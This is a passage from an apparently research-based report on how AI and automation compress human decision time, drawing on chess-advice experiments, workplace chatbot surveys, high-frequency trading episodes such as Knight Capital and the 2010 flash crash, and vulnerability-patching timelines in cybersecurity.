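The puzzles in these experiments were separate, but in most work one decision leads to the next. Chess is a good way to study this because programs can score every move. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, play full games. In some games an AI showed the player the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only marked such moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

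Players who were shown the best move played it quickly, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, which they had to find alone. Players who received only the alert slowed down and thought. Their next move improved by less, but they also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Poulidis and colleagues think that direct advice interrupted the players' train of thought and reduced their effort. The suggested moves may also have been part of the problem. In another chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong program's best move depends on equally good follow-up moves, which an ordinary player may not be able to find. So players might think as hard as before and still do worse, because the advice took them into positions they did not know how to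 handle. If so, it may be better to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player understands.

### Where saved hours go at work

Workers who finish a task early can start another one, which participants in these experiments could not do. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, including accounting, law, teaching and software development. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had not changed average earnings or recorded hours by more than 2%.

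Most people did not save much time. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3% of work time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. But where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both training and their own chatbots, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

"Other job tasks" could include careful thought, but the survey answer doesn't distinguish it from answering more email. Some of these tasks were new work created by the chatbots, including checking their output. About 8% of users had taken on such work where employers didn't encourage chatbot use, and about 17% had where employers actively promoted it. These figures predate the wide use of AI agents, which can save much more time per task and produce much more output to check.

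US data suggest that AI may even lengthen the working day. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded a day's activities in 15-minute steps. They estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, an increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 3.75 more working hours a week. Across the whole period, people in more exposed occupations had less leisure, mainly because they spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

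An extra 3.75 hours is about 9% of a 40-hour week, which seems too much to attribute to chatbots that many people had barely begun to use in 2023. Jiang and colleagues measured which jobs AI might affect, without knowing who used it. The Danish study is probably a better guide to what chatbots did in their first two years because it compared users with non-users, and it found no effect close to this size. However, official records can miss unpaid evening work that a diary would include.

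Jiang and colleagues also found explanations for longer workdays that don't depend on AI saving time. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where employers could use AI to monitor workers. Across the full period, the link between AI and longer hours was strongest where workers had little bargaining power and where their employers faced strong competition. Competition between employers may therefore lengthen the workday even for people who have no personal rivals.

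Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how this happens at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They visited two days a week from April to December 2025 and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. According to an account by Counts for the university, employees nevertheless worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

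This was partly because starting a task had become so easy. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' article, which describes employees running several agents in parallel, or writing code by hand while AI produced another version. They also took up tasks they had long put off, because AI could work on them in the background. Each of these tasks eventually needs a person's attention, which adds to the review load.

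The study is still in progress, covers one technology company, and does not compare its employees with similar people who had no AI. The company may also attract people who like trying new tools. The study is therefore better evidence of how saved time can disappear than of how often it does.

### More work to check

Programmers who use AI agents have to decide how much of the agents' work to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because the agent asks for permission so often. The paper also cites research on experienced developers who took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

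These shortcuts make sense when the agent is usually right and produces more than anyone can read, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss something. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it does not show how much less time teams now spend on code review. But it gives a reason to doubt that faster coding automatically leads to more careful review. Agent developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat the quality of human oversight as separate.

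Theoretical computer scientists face a similar problem with research papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore adopted experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

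The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665, even with the new rules in place. If the same number of reviewers worked the same hours, each paper would get about half as much of their time. Some of the additional papers may be excellent, but reviewers still need time to identify them.

A cap of five does little to stop this kind of growth, because the total can double if many people each submit one more paper. The video may do more to protect thinking, since authors who must explain a proof on camera have a reason to learn it first. This moves some of the deliberation from reviewers to authors, who have months for it. But authors could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, so a good video does not show that they understand the proof. Making submissions public also puts their reputations at risk,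 the effect that Pant and Trombetta described for news outlets. The conference has not taken place yet, so it is too early to say how well the rules work.

### Can better design protect thinking?

People may think less with AI because of how most tools present their answers. If so, better-designed tools could help people without making them think less. The chess study supports this idea. Alerting expert players that a moment was critical gave them over 70% of the benefit of telling them the best move, and they still had to find the move themselves.

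Asking people for their own judgement first also helps. In Swaroop's puzzles, hurried people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation accepted 44% of the flawed advice, while those who saw it straight away accepted 59%. In the water contamination task, some people had 30 minutes but got the chatbot only for the last third. They wrote about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had written only arguments against the company's offer, then added an average of about two in favour after using the chatbot.

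But these designs need time to work. In the 10-minute version of the same task, people who got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays. Weaker chess players gained less from alerts because they more often needed to be told what to do. Poulidis and colleagues recommend direct instructions when speed matters most, such as when a pilot has to avoid a mid-air collision.

Experts may also pay less attention to useful advice from an AI once they have put effort into their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite *Who Goes First? (2022)* for this concern. That study compared clinicians who saw an AI's findings alongside an X-ray with clinicians who first gave their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues also report that the two groups spent about the same time on the task, so making a first judgement does not always slow people down.

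Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation slowed people down in the puzzles. Under time pressure, they took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the recommendation immediately. At those rates, they would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29, with almost the same average score. A manager who counted only correct answers would choose to show the recommendation immediately, although people then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

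Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down only the people who need it. They split participants into two groups by how often they accepted flawed advice from the AI, a tendency that stayed fairly stable during the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among those who accepted flawed advice more often. The others became slower but not significantly more accurate. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be confirmed by a new experiment, but it suggests that software could keep most of the benefit while adding less delay.

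Outside a laboratory, people can get around a chatbot's delay by asking another chatbot, so working arrangements matter as well as software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends deliberate pauses at important points, training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them before their attention fades, and giving them regular practice at the work they oversee. All of these take up some of the hours that AI saves, and a competitor could use those hours to produce more.

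## What happened to human decision time in financial trading?

Financial traders have used comparable automation for longer than competitors in most other fields. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Today nearly all trading in the major markets is electronic, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Most of this automation followed rules and formulas that people had written, rather than using AI in the modern sense, and firms valued it mainly for its speed.

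### The race to pick off old prices

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. The offer with the best price trades first, and if two offers have the same price, the earlier one trades first. Many offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. They earn the spread, the small gap between their two prices.

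Suppose a market maker in New York offers shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies at $100.00. The price of S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the same index, then jumps in Chicago, so the shares are now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer while other firms send orders to buy at $100.00. If it is racing nine equally fast firms, it loses nine times out of ten. Traders call buying at the outdated price "sniping". The firm that gets the shares makes money without knowing anything the others don't.

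Budish and colleagues measured how long such opportunities lasted between S&P 500 futures and one of the largest funds that track the index. The median fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011, as competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture one. But competition did not reduce the median profit, which stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. About a thousand of these opportunities arose each day, and together they were worth around $75 million a year.

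People had already dropped out of this race by 2005. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds, so nobody could have noticed a price gap that lasted 97 milliseconds, let alone thought about it. As in the simple race between two sides, the later speedup didn't change thinking time, which here was already zero. The decision also required little thought, since anyone who saw both prices would know what to do.

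By 2015 the races were far shorter. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. Ordinary market data omit these failures, so earlier researchers could see only who won. The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on that exchange, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was typically only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead of the next firm, a tiny fraction of the time it takes to blink.

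These races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in stock markets worldwide were worth around $5 billion a year in total.

### Why firms keep paying for speed

In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

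Budish and colleagues call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms compete for trades worth $100 million a year, and a faster connection costs $30 million. If neither firm buys it, each wins half the races and earns $50 million. If only one does, it wins every race and keeps $70 million, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, each still wins half the races but keeps only $20 million. Each firm is better off buying the connection whatever the other does, so each ends up with $20 million instead of $50 million.

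In Budish and colleagues' model, market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to snipers, so every investor who trades with them gets a slightly worse price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London data that eliminating these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

Investors probably gained much more from the switch from human to electronic trading than from the later race to make computers slightly faster than each other. Defenders of fast trading credit it with making markets cheaper and easier to trade in, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the switch to electronic trading clearly reduced costs overall. But most of the decline seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Budish and colleagues claim that spreads are wider than necessary, not that they are wider than they were under human traders.

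### Where the thinking went

People in trading firms still deliberate, but mostly before the market opens, when they design and test the algorithms they delegate trading to and decide how much money each one may risk. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that firms' most important investment in the race to trade faster may be skilled people.

Other people invest over months or years, so a few milliseconds hardly matter to them. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, points out that companies report earnings only about once a quarter, or every 8 billion milliseconds, and after the market has closed. An investor can therefore spend an evening reading the report before the next day's main trading session.

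The race can still affect the quality of the work people do in advance. Each check a program makes before sending an order takes time, so a firm that wants to be first has a reason to leave some checks out. Budish cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for evidence that programmers face this trade-off. A careful design that is a few microseconds slow might lose money every day, while a careless one might cause trouble only once in several years.

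Regulators have tried to make firms do some of this thinking. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to set financial limits in advance and to have controls that block orders that exceed them. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an error in Knight's software update for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August 2012. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed an eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched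 it back on. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, the function no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares.

That morning, the faulty function turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones, which led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function. But Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

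When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring software relied on people to notice problems, did not display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop any orders. Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

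Knight was losing so much money each minute that its staff needed to stop trading before they looked for the cause, even though 45 minutes would be plenty of time to deliberate in many situations. They had no procedures for such an incident. Wiener's point about off switches applies here too. With automatic limits, the staff would not have had to recognise the danger themselves, and Knight already used such limits for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

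Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first case under the 2010 rule. Knight's losses came from a software error, and no rival's speed forced the 45-minute deadline on its staff. Faster trading made the losses much larger before people could understand the error.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Many firms' trading programs can also interact badly, even when each one follows its instructions. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, suddenly fell nearly 1,000 points. It quickly recovered much of the loss and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

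WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell S&P 500 futures at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then sold them, often to each other. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell even faster. Whoever chose the 9% rule had apparently not considered that volume could be high when few people really wanted to buy.

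At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let people enter, change or cancel orders.

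Few people could have worked out in five seconds why the market was falling. The pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders build up while no one could trade. The recovery began straight afterwards, which suggests that the pause mattered, but nobody can know what would have happened without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well. The committee also warned that five seconds might be too short if major news caused the fall. In that case, people would need time to decide what the news meant.

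In a survey the month after the crash, over 80% of US financial advisers said that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was the main cause of that day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the three previous days. But programs that behave normally can still make an unusual sale more disruptive, and these seem to have done so by adding to the volume that the selling algorithm followed.

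After the crash, the SEC approved longer pauses for individual shares, under rules that traders call circuit breakers. CNNMoney (2010) reported that if a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. That is enough time to look for news, call a colleague or cancel an order. Since the rule stops everyone at once, no trader falls behind by using the time to think.

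A circuit breaker also has drawbacks. People who urgently need to sell have to wait, and those who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. The pause helps only if people can learn something useful before it ends, and Knight's staff failed to find a fault in their own software in nine times the length of the pause.

### Making a small lead worth less

Circuit breakers interrupt trading only in an emergency. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions to weaken the everyday race for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as one second, and then match them at a single price.

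Suppose a fast firm can react to news sooner than a slow one by a time d, and an auction takes place every T. If news arrives early in the interval, both firms can change their orders before the auction. If it arrives at the very end, neither can. The fast firm has an advantage only when news arrives in a short stretch of length d, in which it still has time to react but the slow firm does not. This gives:

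**value of a speed advantage with auctions = (d ÷ T) × its value in continuous trading**

If a market holds one auction a second instead of trading continuously, a lead of one millisecond is worth a thousandth of what it was before. It is worth even less when several fast firms see the same news, because they must bid against each other, which pushes the price towards its new value. In a continuous market, the first of them to act would get the old price.

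Batch auctions at this pace would reduce the advantage of speed, but they would not give people time to deliberate. Programs would still send most of the orders, though their designers would have less reason to leave out error checks. Some older proposals were for auctions only about three times a day, which would have given people hours to think. Budish and colleagues worry that such a large change could have unintended effects, for example on derivatives markets.

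The economist Jagannathan found that increasing the interval between batch auctions to one minute significantly reduces the severity of price crashes. A minute gives an attentive trader enough time to cancel an order, but not to reconsider an investment.

Speed bumps, another remedy, delay messages on their way into the exchange. If every message waits equally long, the fastest firm still wins the race. An exchange could instead delay only the orders that accept an existing offer, so that market makers have time to withdraw outdated offers. It could also make the delays random, so that a tiny lead would no longer decide who was first. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bumps that exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange and the Chicago Stock Exchange, proposed between 2015 and 2019. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) explains why Budish and colleagues prefer auctions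 to random delays, which leave continuous trading in place.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites a US study in which spreads fell by 2.6% on days when rain or snow disrupted sniping by some of the fastest firms. But it also cites research in which faster technology reduced spreads, by 2% when Swedish market makers got better connections and by 10% after a system upgrade in Japan. Speed may help investors when market makers use it to manage their risks, but harm investors when other firms use it for sniping. A delay that slows both groups equally could therefore lose some of the benefits of speed.

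### Taiwan switches to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. The change let researchers compare the two systems in a real market, although it came while the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere.

Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea. Market makers' losses from trading just before prices moved against them rose by 36.4%, as the theory of sniping predicts. Their other costs and profits together fell by 10.9%. Overall, investors' trading costs rose by 5.1%. The increase came mainly from heavily traded stocks, and the least traded ones had almost no net change.

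Citadel Securities, a large market maker that profits from continuous trading, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that Taiwan's switch to continuous trading made trading cheaper and prices more stable.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
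| Main periods | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Lower |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled across five price levels |
| Trading volume | Up | Up 15% compared with Hong Kong |
| Volatility | Daily price range up | Two-minute volatility down 18% compared with Hong Kong |

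Indriawan and colleagues' result on costs is more convincing than Citadel Securities'. They matched individual stocks, left out the most turbulent months and estimated spreads from the orders that remained after each auction. Citadel Securities used two-minute volatility as a substitute for the spread, although volatility can change for many other reasons. Most of its 18% improvement also comes from a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong's volatility, while Taiwan's fell by only 5.5%.

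But Citadel Securities may be right that continuous trading makes it easier to trade large amounts. It counted shares offered at prices beyond the best one as well, and the number on offer in Hong Kong hardly changed over the same period. It also points out that people in a batch auction must wait to learn whether their order has gone through. Both studies found more trading after the switch, but this isn't necessarily good for investors, since Indriawan and colleagues think sniping probably caused much of the increase.

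Faster auctions can sometimes be better. Taiwan shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this improved the market overall. Perhaps the best interval for trading costs is a few seconds or less, but longer than zero. None of these studies measured whether investors made more careful decisions, and an extra 5 or even 25 seconds would probably not have changed much for someone choosing a stock to hold for years.

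Few exchanges use batch auctions, even though they may reduce costs. Budish attributes this to the more than $1 billion a year that US exchanges earn from selling fast connections and data. In his model with two colleagues, the first exchange to adopt auctions would attract business, but others could copy it and compete away its profit. Existing exchanges can therefore all do better by keeping the current system. Repeated contact between competitors helps preserve a race in this model, whereas it could prevent one in Fudenberg and Koh's. Budish thinks a push from regulators might be enough to get a first exchange to switch.

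### AI agents in trading

AI agents that reason step by step are too slow for a ten-microsecond race, but they can do work that takes a person hours, such as reading company reports or developing a strategy. Much of the remaining human deliberation in trading happens in this slower work. If rival firms all give this work to agents, the speed race could spread to decisions that people still make.

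This had not happened on a large scale by mid-2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in a letter that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could increase quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June, she reported in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

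In markets, Breeden is most concerned that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to such herding. Simulations let researchers look for problems before real money is at stake, but they can miss strategies that firms develop later as they compete.

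Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to oversee every action an agent takes. She suggests that regulators may need new circuit breakers or kill switches (controls that shut a system down) to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Before her remarks, the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, according to a report on the website of the exchange operator Euronext.

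The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion in which experts from finance, technology and universities thought AI agents could shorten decision times enough to make kill switches and circuit breakers less effective. Some also worried that a kill switch could shut down functions that other people depend on. Weighing that harm against the harm of leaving the agents running takes time, so firms and regulators would have to decide in advance which functions must keep running.

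## Who gains time when attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both automate?

In cybersecurity, the same AI can save one side much more time than the other because attackers and defenders do different jobs. An attacker may need only one way into an organisation, while its defenders have to protect every computer and keep them all working. Trading firms, by contrast, race to do the same thing, so equally fast tools give none of them an advantage.

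### From discovery to repair

Much of this contest concerns vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in, steal data or take control. Suppose a researcher finds one in a program that hospitals use for patient records. She reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company confirms the flaw, then writes and publishes a patch (an update that removes the flaw). Each hospital then tests the patch and installs it when it can safely restart its systems.

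Publishing the new version also helps attackers, because its changes suggest where the flaw was. From then on, the hospitals are racing to install it before anyone exploits the flaw. The invented numbers below show how a hospital can be worse off when both sides automate.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What limits the step with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher finds the flaw | 30 | 1 | Computing power |
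| Maker confirms the report | 5 | 5 | Staff who read reports |
| Maker writes and checks the patch | 10 | 2 | Staff who approve the patch |
| Hospital tests the patch | 14 | 10 | Staff and test systems |
| Hospital waits for a safe time to restart | 14 | 14 | Patients who depend on the system |
| Attacker learns to use the flaw after publication | 20 | 1 | Computing power |

Automation shortens the defenders' whole process from 73 days to 32. But the hospital's part, which comes after publication, only drops from 28 days to 24, while the attacker's time drops from 20 days to one. As a result, the hospital is exposed for 23 days instead of 8, and its decision window shrinks from 20 days to one.

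Real organisations have similar delays. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how reports of flaws have arrived faster than people can check them, forcing some reporting programmes to close, including one for the widely used data-transfer tool cURL. The security company watchTowr explains in The Hacker News that patches also have to wait for stability tests, business approvals and "change windows", the agreed periods when staff may alter working systems.

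This caution is reasonable. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines in 2024. If users accept only one restart a day, defenders can't install patches more often than that, however quickly AI writes them. Engineers can avoid some restarts with live patching, which changes a program while it runs. AI could also do more of the safety testing, which still takes the hospital in the example 10 days.

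For now, patching can be very slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes a US health research official as saying that patching software in health care takes 491 days on average. If AI saved two weeks of programming, the average would still be 477 days.

### Attacks that come before the patch

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. The number is negative if the attack comes first, and security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, based on work by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins.

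The mean can be −7 days even when attackers first use most flaws after the patch. Suppose they first use three flaws 2, 5 and 10 days after the patch, and two others 12 and 40 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 2 days after the patch. The mean can also fall after the patch when attackers first use most flaws before it. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis before a patch existed, yet the mean that year was 5 days after the patch.

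The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed. Organisations could probably have taken their time over most of the others if they had known which ones.

Rapid7 also measured how long the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took to add flaws to its public list of those that attackers are known to use. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Another tracker, the Zero Day Clock, puts the average time-to-exploit at under 20 hours, though Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* cites doubts about that figure's relevance. These figures suggest that attacks are coming sooner, but a particular hospital can't tell from them how long it has.

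Faster patching cannot protect the first victims of an attack that begins before a patch exists, but it can protect others. In 2025, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a patch existed, and three more joined in after Microsoft released patches in late July. An organisation that the early attackers had missed could still protect itself from the later ones by patching quickly.

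AI probably explains little of the fall in time-to-exploit up to 2025. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI" and blames most of them on ordinary human and systemic failures. But according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers are using AI to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours". Both could be right, since AI may speed up attacks on published flaws without being the reason most break-ins succeed.

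### Are organisations patching faster?

Three sets of figures for 2025 seem to conflict on whether defenders fixed flaws faster. In the 2026 edition of its yearly study of data breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The security company Qualys supplied patching records for that study, and in those records the median held steady at 9 days, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Customers of the security-testing company Synack cut their mean repair time from 63 days to 38, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026).

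| | Verizon's study | Qualys's records | Synack's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time | Up from 32 to 43 days | Steady at 9 days | Down from 63 to 38 days |
| Type of average | Median | Median | Mean |
| What counts as a repair | The flaw is fully patched | One instance of the flaw is closed | The flaw is fixed |
| Which flaws | Those on CISA's list | Those on CISA's list | Those Synack found in customers' systems |
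| Size of sample | Over 13,000 organisations | Over a billion records across four years | Over 11,000 flaws |

The 9-day and 43-day figures probably differ mostly because they measure different things. A hospital that patches half its computers within 9 days but can't restart the last one until day 43 could produce both numbers. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, so the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs and may be too optimistic.

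Synack's figures describe a smaller and more unusual group. Its customers pay for frequent testing, and managers have a strong reason to fix a flaw once a tester has shown that an attacker could use it. The figures are also a little unclear, because a fall from 63 days to 38 is 40%, but Synack (2026) reports an average reduction of 47% across all severity levels. It also reports that customers fixed critical flaws 25 days faster, which is the difference between 63 and 38, so those two numbers may cover only critical flaws.

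Verizon blames the slowdown on the number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data end in October 2025, before AI-assisted discovery surged, so AI can't have caused much of this.

Qualys's records show the same growth in work, with 527 million instances of listed flaws in 2025 compared with 296 million in 2024, though some of the increase may come from Qualys scanning more computers. After 28 days, 35% were still open, up from 27% the year before. Organisations had therefore closed about 343 million instances by that point, almost 60% more than the roughly 216 million closed the year before, but the total number of instances had grown by 78%.

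Abbasi relays Verizon's suggestion that these records may show a "speed of light" for repairs that people must sort, schedule and approve. But in 2024, when the load was smaller, organisations closed a larger share of flaws than in either of the two previous years. The limit therefore seems to be more on how many repairs they can handle at once than on how quickly they can make one.

Most of the companies that publish these figures also sell a remedy. Abbasi concludes that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap and recommends automatic repair, which Qualys sells. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) draws on the same study, to which Tenable also supplied data, and recommends Tenable's own product. Synack benefits from alarming news about attackers and from good news about its customers. These commercial interests don't make the measurements wrong, but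 they are a reason to trust the conclusions less than the measurements.

### What defenders have gained

AI can now do some of the defenders' slowest technical work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, where systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

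The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Organisers supplied ready-made ways to feed test inputs into the software, which a defender may not have for an unfamiliar program. The scoring also rewarded haste. A patch was worth six points if a team submitted it immediately and three at the last minute, while a team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only about 6% of its score for it. A hospital that could lose its patient records to a bad patch would care much more about accuracy. Teams also did not have to install patches on systems that people were using.

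AI can also help with alert triage, which means deciding which warnings from security software deserve attention. Triage has become more urgent because criminals now divide the work, with one group breaking in and another, often a ransomware gang, taking over. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

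But defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds to act, because the second group may not use its access immediately. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends treating seemingly minor alerts as urgent and removing the intruder before that activity starts. Without good automatic sorting of alerts, following this advice would greatly increase the review load.

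Organisations got better at spotting intruders themselves. They were the first to notice in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43%, and took about nine days, compared with 25 when an outsider had to tell them. But the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this largely to spies and to North Korean workers hired under false identities. Both try to stay hidden for months, and triaging alerts faster does little to catch intruders who don't set any off.

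### Why a head start runs out

Defenders can also gain time through a disclosure embargo, in which the people who know about a flaw agree not to publish it until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. An embargo works without attackers' agreement as long as they don't know about the flaw, whereas a trading pause works because it binds every trader.

This protection weakens when others can find the same flaw. It happened to one of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's competition, which the software's maintainers discovered and patched in parallel. If attackers have a constant chance r of finding a flaw each month, then:

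**chance that the flaw is still secret after t months = (1 − r)^t**

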